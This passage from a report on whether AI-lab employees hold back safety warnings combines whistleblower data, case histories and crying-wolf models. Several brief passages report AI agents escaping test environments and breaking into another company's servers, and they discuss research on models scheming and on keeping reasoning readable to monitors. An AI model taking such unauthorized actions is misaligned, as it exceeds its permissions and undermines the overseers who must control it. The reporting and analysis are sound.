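| US workers who reported wrongdoing, 2011 (CFA Institute) | Retaliation | 22% |
| Australian public sector whistleblowers (Crime and Corruption Commission) | Bad treatment by managers or co-workers | 22% |
| US federal employees identified as the source, 1992 and 2010 (*Blowing The Whistle*) | Threats or acts of reprisal | About 33% |
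| Staff who reported at 46 Australian and New Zealand organizations (HRM) | Bad treatment by the organization | 42% |
| 30 notable whistleblowers (Beri and Baker) | Retaliation | 57% to 67% |
| 897 employees who reported internally, then sued (Dey and colleagues) | Any retaliation | About 80% |
| 17 employees who exposed corporate fraud (Dyck and colleagues) | Dismissal, forced resignation or altered duties | 82% |

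The share of people harmed is lowest in the broad surveys and highest among people who went to court or became known for exposing a major fraud. Bad treatment can itself drive someone to a lawyer or a journalist, and larger accusations provoke stronger reactions. An AI company employee who raises a doubt about a test result is probably more like the people in the broad surveys. But she will have heard of the people in the court and major fraud cases and may base her expectations on them.

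Almost all these figures rely on whistleblowers' own accounts, which personnel records can help check. At the US Department of Veterans Affairs, whistleblowers were ten times as likely as their peers to face disciplinary action within a year of reporting, according to the Whistleblowers Blog, an advocacy site summarizing a government audit. Retaliation is the obvious explanation, but it may not be the only one, because employees who expect to be disciplined have a motive to report first, as the less productive employees in the Hamburg experiment did.

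### Comparing people who were right with people who were wrong

To learn how much a false alarm harms the person who raises it, we'd want to follow two groups who made similar reports, one that was right and one that was honestly mistaken. Very few studies do anything like this. The closest concerns scientists who accused colleagues of research misconduct, such as fabricating data. The US Office of Research Integrity's *ORI Annual Report 1995* (1996) describes a study the office commissioned of 68 whistleblowers whose cases had closed.

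Of the 68 whistleblowers, 69% had at least one bad experience as a result, and 25% suffered something serious, such as losing a position or being refused tenure or a pay rise. About 62% considered the long-term impact on their careers and lives neutral, 28% negative and 10% mixed. The whistleblowers seldom mentioned benefits, although one in four said their self-esteem had improved.

The annual report has one sentence on this comparison, which states that whistleblowers had bad experiences "whether or not the allegation was substantiated". So an investigation that proved them right didn't reliably protect them. But the sentence doesn't establish that people who were right and people who were wrong suffered equally often. If half of the 68 had been in each group, a gap of 20 percentage points could easily have been due to chance. An unsubstantiated allegation may also be true, and the study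 doesn't separate out people who made an honest mistake.

The timing of the trouble helps explain why being right gave whistleblowers so little protection. *A Question of Integrity*, a Los Angeles Times article apparently about the same study, reports that trouble was most likely to come during the investigation, before anyone had settled who was right. Two in five whistleblowers were pressured to drop the allegation or faced countercharges, and one in four were ostracized.

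A penalty imposed before the verdict falls on everyone who reports, whether they are right or wrong, but it still raises K. Suppose a correct report gains a scientist 10 points of standing and a mistaken one loses her 10, so K is 1. If everyone who reports also loses 4 points during the inquiry, the gain shrinks to 6, the loss grows to 14 and K rises to 2.3. In the earlier example of 2,000 suspicious signs, the hit rate would fall from 32% to about 19%. If her institution then forgave honest mistakes after the inquiry, she would still lose the 4 points. The hit rate would rise to about 39%, well below the rate under full protection.

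Vindication did matter in Australia, but the evidence is about how whistleblowers felt, not how others treated them. Smith and Brown found that whistleblowers were likely to be satisfied with the handling of their report only if the investigation vindicated them and someone kept them informed. Those who had been treated badly were also less willing to report again. The American scientists were more willing, with 68% saying they would make another allegation and another 12% saying they probably would. Even among those who suffered severe consequences, more than half said they would do it again. But these people had already spoken up once, and colleagues who watched may have drawn a different lesson.

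This evidence shows that G, the gain from a correct report, is often small and sometimes negative, but it doesn't give a usable value for K. Two well-known disasters show more of what happens when the person raising the alarm isn't certain. Both are famous because the danger was real, so we can't use them to estimate how often such warnings are mistaken.

### The engineers who wanted pictures of Columbia

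The space shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of foam insulation weighing less than a kilogram broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the strike the next day in films of the launch, but no camera had a clear view of the spot it hit. They knew that something had struck the wing hard, but not whether it had done any damage.

The US military had satellites and telescopes that might have photographed Columbia's wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported in August 2003, counted three separate requests for such pictures in the first week of the flight. Managers asked whether there was a "mandatory" need for them, found no formal requirement and did not pursue the matter. But the engineers needed the pictures to find out how bad the damage was. The board noted that they had to prove the shuttle was unsafe,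 when NASA normally required proof that it was safe.

Rodney Rocha, one of the leaders of the team assessing the strike, wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and close to irresponsible. He showed it to a colleague but never sent it to management. He told investigators that he hadn't wanted to jump the chain of command. Other members of the team said that if they had pressed the point, peers and managers might have singled them out for ridicule. The Ontario nurses described much the same fear. The engineers felt it even though a false alarm would have required little more than some of the crew's time and a favor from the military.

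Fear was only part of the problem. Foam had come off the tank on many earlier flights and all of those shuttles had returned, so managers regarded it as a maintenance matter. (A hundred safe flights are weaker evidence than they seem. If each flight had carried a 3% risk of disaster, there would still be a 5% chance of getting through all hundred.) Some managers also believed that nothing could be done for a damaged shuttle in orbit, so they saw no point in taking pictures. And the requests had gone through informal routes, so senior managers didn't realize how many engineers supported them. The team eventually presented an analysis without pictures, using a computer model designed for much smaller debris, and it reassured managers.

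Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. The board concluded that if NASA had recognized the damage early enough, a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but possible.

A rule that let any engineer with a plausible worry get pictures of the wing, without first proving it was damaged, would probably have helped more than a guarantee that nobody would mock a mistaken warning. With that guarantee, Rocha might have sent his email and his colleagues might have argued harder, but they had already asked for pictures and their managers had refused.

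### Li Wenliang's message to his classmates

On 30 December 2019, Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital, told a private chat group of former medical school classmates that seven people linked to a local seafood market had SARS. The disease had killed hundreds of people in China in 2002 and 2003. Li had seen a patient's laboratory report that pointed to a SARS coronavirus. He soon added that the exact type of coronavirus was still being worked out, and asked the group to warn their families but not to pass the message on.

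After someone passed on Li's claim about SARS, his hospital questioned him. On 3 January the police had him sign a reprimand that called the claim untrue and threatened legal consequences if he persisted. City police had already announced that they had dealt with eight people for spreading rumors about the outbreak.

Li was technically wrong, because the patients didn't have SARS but a new disease, later named COVID-19, caused by a closely related virus. The difference hardly mattered for his purpose, which was to get doctors to protect themselves. But the police judged his message by whether its exact wording was true, and no doctor in Wuhan could have met that standard on 3 January while saying anything useful about the disease.

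Li had also chosen what looked like the safest possible channel. He told a few old classmates, much as an employee might ask the person at the next desk, and this was safe only until someone shared a screenshot.

Li Wenliang went back to work, caught the coronavirus and died on 7 February 2020. Six weeks later, national investigators found that the police had acted improperly in reprimanding him, and the Wuhan police withdrew the reprimand and apologized to his family.

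A rule protecting reasonable mistakes would have covered what Li wrote, but it wouldn't have lifted the city health authority's order that nobody release information about the outbreak without permission. That order also kept people in Wuhan silent, and it applied even to statements that were entirely correct. Ai Fen, who ran the emergency department at Li's hospital, had circulated the laboratory report that reached Li. The hospital reprimanded her harshly, and she stopped speaking about the disease outside her department, though she told her staff to wear protective clothing. In March 2020 she told the Chinese magazine *Renwu* that if she had known what was coming, she would have ignored the reprimand and told everyone she could.

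## What is known about staff who warn inside AI companies

Nobody seems to have published a figure for underreporting inside AI companies, and there is no public equivalent of hospital patient records to check staff concerns against. The evidence so far is a little survey data, some leaks to journalists, and a handful of dismissals and resignations, most of them disputed.

### Surveys of AI staff

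AIWI has opened an anonymous survey to every employee of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI. The questions cover barriers to speaking up and how companies evaluate concerns. AIWI plans to publish a report, but it doesn't appear to have released any results as of early December 2026. The results may be hard to interpret because respondents can skip any question, including which company they work for, and AIWI checks that they are insiders partly by asking trivia that only insiders should know. People who have had a bad experience may also be more likely than others to complete the fifteen-minute survey.

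*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% of AI workers surveyed by the firm Movchan Agency had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because raising it felt professionally risky. More than half (54%) had done so more than once.

The 82% is the share of workers who kept quiet about a concern at least once, so it doesn't measure the share of concerns that went unspoken. If every worker had had exactly two such concerns, these answers would mean that 68% of the concerns went unspoken. But if every worker had had ten, and kept quiet about each with a probability of 16%, about 82% of them would still have kept quiet at least once, and about half more than once.

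The question also doesn't distinguish engineers who kept quiet about an inflated accuracy figure from those who kept quiet about a deceptive agent. When Movchan asked for reasons, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% cited fear of losing equity. Employers could do either to someone whose warning was right, so neither figure measures the fear of being wrong.

Journalists have found worried staff at AI companies. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a government-commissioned report whose co-author called the level of concern "difficult to overstate". *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who thought the gap between the power of AI and human control over it was widening dangerously fast. But these accounts don't show how much goes unsaid inside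 the companies, because someone who talks to a reporter may well have told a manager first.

Legal restrictions keep some staff from speaking publicly. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) describes growing frustration with such restrictions at Google DeepMind in London. The restrictions apply whether or not the speaker is right, as did the order that kept doctors in Wuhan from talking about the COVID-19 outbreak.

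### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

In most of the well-known AI cases, the person who spoke up was right or the facts are still unsettled. The main exception is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that LaMDA, a language model he was testing for biased language, was sentient. He took this claim to executives in April. Google's ethicists and technical staff reviewed it and told him the evidence didn't support it.

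Lemoine then invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and spoke to a representative of a congressional committee. In June, Google put him on paid leave for breaching confidentiality, the *Washington Post* ran his story, and he published a transcript of his conversations with the model. Google fired him in July. It called his claims "wholly unfounded" and said he had persistently broken its rules on data security.

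Most AI researchers agreed that he was wrong. A model trained on human writing can produce fluent sentences about its feelings whether or not it has any, so the transcript was weak evidence. But there is no agreed test for sentience, so nobody could strictly disprove the claim.

Google said it fired Lemoine for disclosing confidential information. The timing gives that some support, since Google kept him on for about two months after he raised the matter internally. But much of the public reaction was mockery of his claim, and other Google engineers had no way to tell how much of his trouble came from being wrong and how much from going public. Lemoine was also unusual in worrying about harm to a model rather than harm caused by one.

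This is the closest thing on public record to a penalty for a false alarm at an AI company. It's a poor guide to how companies usually treat honest mistakes, because newspapers don't report cases where a manager hears a mistaken concern, thanks the employee and closes the matter.

### Two million dollars and a contract

OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left the company in 2024 after losing confidence that it would act responsibly as its systems approached human-level ability. At the time, OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticize it, or lose equity they had already earned. Bullock and Arnold note that the terms covered even criticism based on public facts.

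Kokotajlo refused to sign. According to AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?*, he risked about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth. After press coverage, OpenAI apologized and promised not to enforce the terms. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Kokotajlo was right about the contracts, but it is still unsettled whether he was right in his larger warning about how OpenAI would handle far more capable systems.

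The agreement covered true criticism as well as false, so someone with proof would have lost the same $2 million as someone with a hunch. Credit for a correct warning could not plausibly have made up for that loss, so the gain from being right, in the earlier formula, was negative. AIWI repeats an estimate from the online forum LessWrong that such terms had bound more than 500 former employees, of whom only five had publicly confirmed their release.

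Kokotajlo was also one of 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who signed a June 2024 open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) quotes the signers' complaint that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". The signers added that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline. Six of the 13 withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

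### Dismissals with two explanations

In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to the planned launch of an "adult mode" and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who cite the case in arguing for a stronger law, concede that hardly anyone could prove it was retaliation. (Koch founded AIWI.) Nobody has shown that her fears about the launch were mistaken.

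When a safety executive is dismissed soon after raising an objection, the timing is weaker evidence of retaliation than it seems, because her job is to object to things. If she raises a serious objection every month or so, any dismissal, for any reason, will come within weeks of one.

Devin Kim joined xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in 2024 as one of its early engineers and soon rose to a leadership position. In a lawsuit filed in June 2026, he claims that his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected his proposals for safety mechanisms and abruptly fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to company leaders on AI safety. Kim had argued that neglecting safety on the chatbot Grok "virtually guaranteed" that xAI would break the law, in ways ranging from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer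 Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the company did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

A court has yet to decide why xAI fired him. Part of his warning looks well founded. In the month he was fired, more than 30 current and former xAI workers told journalists that Grok had produced child sexual abuse material when users asked for it. AIWI also says the company's safety organization had only two or three people for most of 2025. It is much harder to determine whether Grok would have helped anyone build a weapon, and we may never find out from the lawsuit.

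In the most recent and most disputed case, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. Two of them had helped investigate the July break-in, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. All three had posted publicly in September about safety or the need to slow down. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, they deny being the source of a leak to the press and say they acted within the working norms of the time.

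The three researchers give different accounts of why they were dismissed. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the break-in. He says OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning readable to human monitors, and says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang says the company cited her access to an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, that she had asked the IT department to remove it, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake she told the executive "within minutes", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

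OpenAI says an investigation found a "pattern of misconduct" in the handling of research information that went beyond sharing it with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader praised the three researchers' work and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." But OpenAI did not directly answer reporters who asked which policies the researchers had broken. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three feared the company might retreat from a recent safety commitment, which OpenAI denies.

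Neither side claims that the researchers' warnings were false, and OpenAI says it agrees with them that advanced models should stay easy to monitor. If the company dismissed them for warning, it punished them for being right, or at least for saying something inconvenient that it accepts.

The case does bear on honest mistakes in one way, because an employee can be wrong about the rules as well as the facts. The three wrote that if last month's normal conduct is now grounds for dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". A researcher who wants a METR evaluator's opinion on a strange log may be fairly sure that the log is worth a look but not know whether she is allowed to send it. If Wang's account is accurate, she admitted an honest mistake at once and OpenAI still counted it against her. Colleagues who believe her may become more careful with email, but also slower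 to admit mistakes.

Staff may hold back concerns even if they aren't sure that OpenAI retaliated. An employee with $2 million of equity at stake who sees a 0.5% chance of being dismissed for raising a concern risks an average of $10,000 each time she raises one.

### Leaving in order to speak

Other employees resigned before their companies could act against them. David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit in October 2026 and wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company "has thrived by trial and error". He warned that failures would become more dangerous as the technology improved, and cited OpenAI's failure to keep its AI from going rogue during testing. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) also quotes him describing his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. The failure he cited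 did happen, but nobody can know yet whether trial and error will eventually end in catastrophe.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees responded in agreement.

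Coxon and Robinson made a large sacrifice by giving up their jobs, but neither case shows a company punishing anyone. People who resign also warn too late to be much use as testers, because they can describe the company's general direction but are no longer there to notice anything strange in its logs.

Some people who leave do well afterwards. By the time Kim sued, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had named him president. The six named insiders in AIWI's collection come from large technology companies as well as AI labs. Three went on to found organizations, and one still works for the company he or she criticized. Another, Lukasz Krupski, reported safety problems at Tesla and won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation, but still can't find work. AIWI chose its cases from more than 70, and in all six named cases the company changed something in response, so they can't represent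 people whose companies ignored them.

AIWI also identified 16 cases, in about a year, of insiders who took concerns to journalists anonymously. It infers that anonymous reporting is overtaking public disclosure. That may be right, but named whistleblowers often become known only years later, so the latest year's figures understate public disclosure. Transformer points out that OpenAI's channels for concerns run through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company. Some staff may therefore trust a reporter more. But anonymity gives sources only limited protection. One of the 16 cases concerns a custom version of ChatGPT that OpenAI's security team used to compare news stories based on leaks with internal messages and work out who had seen the information.

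### Would forgiving mistakes have helped?

The question from the start of the report, whether a promise to forgive honest mistakes would have changed anything, gives mostly negative answers here.

| Case | Was the warning right? | Would a promise to forgive honest mistakes have protected the person? |
|---|---|---|
| Blake Lemoine, Google | Most experts think not | Partly: from penalties for the claim, but not for breaching confidentiality |
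| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | Yes about the contracts; the rest is unsettled | No: the contract penalized true criticism as well |
| Safety executive, OpenAI | Unsettled | No: OpenAI did not accuse her of a mistaken warning |
| Devin Kim, xAI | Partly supported, otherwise unsettled | No: he says xAI fired him for pressing for safety |
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni, OpenAI | OpenAI says it agrees about monitoring | Only if the promise covered mistakes about the rules |
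| David Robinson, OpenAI | Yes about the testing failure; his forecast is unsettled | He resigned, so there was no penalty to lift |

Unlike these people, the researcher with the gap in her log is considering raising a doubt internally, through the proper channel, about something that will probably turn out to be harmless. The public record contains no example of an AI company punishing someone for that. It would be unlikely to contain one even if such punishment were common, because the penalty would be a cooler tone in meetings or a weaker review.

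Still, retaliation against people who are right can also silence people who are unsure, because it may come before anyone knows the facts. This happened to many of the scientists who reported misconduct.

### The argument about crying wolf

So far the penalty for a false alarm has fallen on the person who raises it. People who write about AI risk also debate whether false alarms make everyone who warns later less credible.

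Katja Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI experts, believes that people who see real risks are scared to voice them. The best argument for her view is that neither managers nor the public learn of the warnings that frightened employees keep to themselves, so there could be far too few warnings even if many of those on record were false alarms. There is also some evidence of private worry. In a 2023 survey by Grace and her colleagues, between 38% and 51% of AI researchers, depending on the wording of the question, put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more.

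However, that survey doesn't show that the researchers were afraid to say so. Many say it openly, and others may keep quiet because a 10% chance of something decades away doesn't come up much at work. Grace's claim needs evidence about people who wanted to speak and didn't. The Movchan figures come closest, but they cover much more than fear of looking alarmist.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), see a different problem, which they call the Lemoine effect. The first person to raise an alarm about a new technology is likely to be the most easily alarmed, so the alarm comes too early and experts correctly dismiss it. By the time the danger is real, the subject has become a joke, and serious people don't want to bring it up.

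The first half of this argument is statistically sound. If 1,000 people each look at a different harmless oddity, and all of them are as reluctant to report as the staff with K = 5 in the earlier example, there is still a 41% chance that at least one of them raises a false alarm. With enough observers, a false alarm is almost certain, and one person's mistake is weak evidence about the judgment of the others.

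The second half of the claim, that ridicule then closes the subject, doesn't fit what happened after Google fired Lemoine. Less than three years later, Anthropic announced a research program on whether AI models might have experiences that matter morally. Public warnings about dangerous AI have multiplied since 2022, and Coxon's posts reached an enormous audience. Ridicule could still have a weaker effect. Some engineers may have held back warnings in 2023 because they remembered the jokes about Lemoine, and nobody else would know they had.

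Grace's argument and the Lemoine effect also support different conclusions about when to warn. If fear is holding back real warnings, more people should speak earlier. But a conscientious employee has a reason to wait, beyond any fear for her own career, if early alarms make audiences less receptive to later ones. This conflict would go away if audiences judged each warning on its own evidence, as they should, but an employee has to plan for how they actually respond.

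Critics of AI warnings think people have good reason to doubt them. Some say AI companies exaggerate the danger, since calling a product frighteningly powerful also advertises it. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. On this view, the companies have raised false alarms for years, so people also doubt warnings from their staff.

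People can fairly suspect that a company's warnings about its own products are advertising. That suspicion is less plausible for Kim, who says he lost his job over his warnings, or for Coxon and Robinson, who left their jobs. A company can also delay a release as a precaution without claiming that disaster is certain. If a delay had a 5% chance of preventing serious harm, it would look silly afterwards 19 times out of 20, even if it was wise.

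In a more careful criticism, *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, compares studies of AI "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers don't want, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers wanted to believe that apes could learn language, relied on striking anecdotes and read human intentions into behavior that had simpler explanations. A chimpanzee called Nim seemed to be making sentences, but when his own trainers reviewed the videotapes, they found that he was largely copying their signs. Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in scheming research, including reliance on anecdotes and lack of a strong theory. If experimenters set up a situation that practically invites a model to deceive, the result may show little about what the model would do otherwise.

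Events have since answered part of this criticism. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers while working on a test, without anyone coaxing them into a dramatic story. Huamani notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic announced that summer that models had got out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real systems. These were intrusions whatever the motive, but they don't show what the models wanted, if anything, so Summerfield and colleagues' warning against reading motives into a transcript applies to them too.

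A concern doesn't have to meet the standard of a published finding. An engineer who asks two colleagues to look at a gap in a log doesn't need the controls and theory that a scientist should have before announcing that models scheme, because the engineer is asking for the work that would supply the evidence. Staff may confuse the two standards and say nothing until they could defend the claim in print. Better methods for telling real deception from harmless quirks would help both scientists and engineers.

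How much a false alarm should lower trust in the next warning depends on how often an unreliable source is right. Suppose a manager thinks her staff's warnings are equally likely to be good, meaning half are real, or poor, meaning one in ten is real. She then starts out giving each warning a 30% chance of being real. One false alarm lowers that to 24%, and ten in a row lower it to about 10%. If missing a real problem is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, any warning with more than a 5% chance of being real is worth checking, so she should still listen. But if only one in a hundred poor warnings is real, ten false alarms in a row lower the chance to about 1%, and she can reasonably stop listening.

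The critics are right that a long run of false alarms can justify ignoring a source, but people tend to lump together sources that have little to do with each other. Lemoine's reading of a chat transcript, a company's caution over GPT-2 and a tester's missing log entries rest on different evidence, so if one proves to be a false alarm, that is little reason to doubt the others.

### Staff who do speak

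The strongest evidence against widespread fear is the number of AI staff who have signed a warning by name. In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Korbak and colleagues report that 394 of them were from OpenAI. Two years earlier, the four current OpenAI employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter all did so anonymously.

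The fired researchers also say that, until their dismissal, staff at OpenAI "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly". They had good reason to criticize the company, so the remark deserves some weight. It may be less true of people who didn't work on safety, or whose doubts would have delayed a release.

Signing together probably does lower the personal risk. If a company were prepared to fire ten people over a letter, each signer would face a 50% chance of dismissal among 20 signers, but only about 2.5% among 394. With so many names, no one stands out as the troublemaker. The reward shrinks too, since the 394th signature adds little and brings the signer no credit. But a signer who mainly wants the letter to succeed still benefits fully if it does, while sharing the risk with everyone else.

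Signing a letter as a group protects the first signers least, because they sign before many others have. People who become known for the letter's ideas also remain easy to identify. Wang says she coined the term "pacing" that the letter made popular, and she lost her job about two months later. OpenAI denies any connection, and one person's dismissal isn't enough to establish one.

Signing a letter about policy also carries little risk of being proved wrong. The signers asked a government to prepare for a danger, and nothing in a log file the following week could refute that request. The researcher with the gap in her log would be making a claim about one agent on one night, under her own name, and two colleagues would know within days whether she had wasted their time. In the Movchan survey, 72% of AI workers said they would personally support a memorandum to pause the development of AI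 capabilities, and 82% admitted they had sat through a meeting without mentioning a concern.

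## What happens when false alarms cost too little

If the researcher reports the gap in her log and it turns out to be a logging fault, two of her colleagues lose most of a week. The company can promise never to hold that against her, but her colleagues will still have lost the time. If this happens often enough, they may stop taking warnings seriously, including the real ones.

### The shepherd and his neighbors

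Suppose a shepherd sees something move at the edge of a wood. Shouting for help takes an hour out of his day, and a wolf attack would lose him 100 hours. Shouting is worth it to him if the chance of a wolf is above 1%, so he will accept up to 99 false alarms to prevent one attack.

His ten neighbors also lose an hour each when they run up the hill. An attack would hurt them too, since the wolf might come for their sheep next, but each would lose only the equivalent of ten hours. They should answer a shout only if the chance of a wolf is above 10%, which means at most nine false alarms for each attack.

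Suppose that in one year the shepherd sees 100 faint signs, each with a 2% chance of being a wolf, and ten clear signs, each with a 50% chance. If he shouts every time, he raises 110 alarms for about seven wolves. Only about 6% of his shouts are for a real wolf, so neighbors who can't tell one shout from another do better to stay at home, and he faces all seven wolves alone. If he shouted only at the clear signs, his neighbors would come, and he would face only about two wolves alone.

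The village as a whole should accept about 17 false alarms per attack, because an answered shout takes 11 hours of everyone's combined time and an attack loses them 200. That number differs from both the shepherd's and the neighbors'. To get the shepherd to accept 17, the village should charge him for a little under half of his neighbors' time. If it charged him for all of their time, he would accept only eight, because he would bear all 11 hours of each shout but only his own 100-hour share of the loss from an attack.

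### More reports than anyone can check

The earlier example of 2,000 suspicious signs left out the work of checking reports. If staff report anything with at least a 5% chance of being real, they send in 398 reports, 85 of them about real problems. If two people need a week to check each report, checking them all would keep about 17 people busy for a year.

Suppose the company has only five investigators. They have time for about 115 reports, and if they pick these at random, they will find about 25 of the real problems. At the company where a false alarm hurts staff as much as a correct warning helps them, staff send in only 45 reports. Five investigators can check all of these and will find 32 real problems, so the company with more reluctant staff catches more.

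That result depends on the investigators choosing reports at random. Having many weak reports does most of its harm when investigators can't tell them from the strong ones. If the investigators could start with the reports that had the strongest evidence, the 115 they checked would include about 56 real problems, far more than at the stricter company.

### Banks that report too much

Banks face this problem when they report possible money laundering. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, points out that the US government fines banks for failing to report a transaction that turns out to be criminal, but not for reporting an innocent one. A bank also can't fit everything it knows about a customer into a short report, so the government has trouble telling strong suspicions from weak ones.

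In Takáts's model, a bank compares the cost of filing a report with the fine it risks by not filing. Suppose that 1% of transactions are money laundering and that the bank reads each transaction correctly 90% of the time. A transaction that looks innocent has about a 1 in 900 chance of being criminal. If a report costs $50 and the government uncovers 5% of the laundering that banks don't report, a fine above roughly $890,000 makes it cheaper for the bank to report every transaction, however innocent it looks. As the fine rises from zero, prosecutions first increase, then fall back to where they started once banks report everything and the government learns nothing from the reports.

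Takáts finds some support for this in American records. The number of reports from banks grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004, while money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. But prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases. The decline also began before 2002, when the agency that receives the reports issued its first fines, although other penalties had been rising since the 1990s.

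Pressure on banks had better results in Italy. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) studied 736 banks in 2012 and 2013 and compared those that regulators inspected with similar banks that they didn't. After an inspection, banks filed about 18% more reports. High-risk and low-risk reports, as graded by the Italian authorities, rose by broadly similar amounts, so the extra reports were about as useful as the old ones. This fits Takáts's model, which also predicts that moderate pressure helps. The Italian banks were filing few reports, with a median of two per bank per quarter.

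American banks and other financial firms file far more. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), from the agency that collects the reports, counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports that year, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. About one in ten of the criminal investigations that the US tax authority opened began with one of these reports. But about seven in ten of its new cases had at least one report about the main suspect, so investigators often search the reports once they already have a suspect. Weak reports do much less harm when investigators search for the ones they need than when somebody has to work through them all.

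FinCEN also evaluates tips from individual whistleblowers, and it received 198 new ones that year. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, since banks handle vast numbers of transactions. Still, banks risk a fine for saying nothing, a risk individual employees usually don't face.

An AI company could accidentally create the banks' problem if it disciplined everyone who overlooked a warning sign before an incident but no one who raised a false alarm. Staff would soon report every gap in the logs to protect themselves. Mondaq's *SAR Quality Over Quantity* quotes an investigator on the effect of reporting too much: "If everything is important, then nothing is important."

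### Do people stop listening?

About three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms. If people learn from repeated false alarms to ignore warnings, more people should die where false alarms are more common. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that pattern in tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher, after controlling for other differences such as the tornado's strength.

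However, Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and didn't observe whether people had ignored the warnings. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people what they had done after a recent warning. When a county's share of false alarms was ten percentage points higher, the odds that someone there took protective action were about 18% lower. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about this result. It is also harder to explain by a loss of trust, because many people hadn't noticed the false alarms. Nearly two thirds of the people they asked rated false alarms in their area as very rare, though in most areas more than half of all warnings were false.

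Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and didn't find that false alarms made people less likely to respond to tornado warnings. A county's actual share of false alarms didn't predict whether people took shelter, and those who thought false alarms were common were more likely to do so. But in the average respondent's county, nearly 90% of warnings were false. The surveys therefore mostly compared places with many false alarms to places with even more, and would have missed any loss of trust that sets in at a lower rate.

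Experiments can vary the false alarm rate while holding everything else constant. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had students decide whether to salt a town's roads on each of 60 imaginary winter nights. Salting cost $1,000 of play money, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was cheaper on average whenever the chance of frost was above 20%. A computer program advised most of the students, recommending salt at a 10% chance of frost for some and only at 20%, 30% or 40% for others. LeClerc (2014) gives the detailed results in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*.

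| Program advised salt at | False alarms | Freezing nights with no warning | Average trust (1 to 6) | Average expected cost per night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of frost | 38 | 0 | 2.33 | $1,056 |
| 20% | 29 | 2 | 2.63 | $1,019 |
| 30% | 18 | 6 | 2.74 | $1,012 |
| 40% | 8 | 11 | 2.76 | $1,020 |

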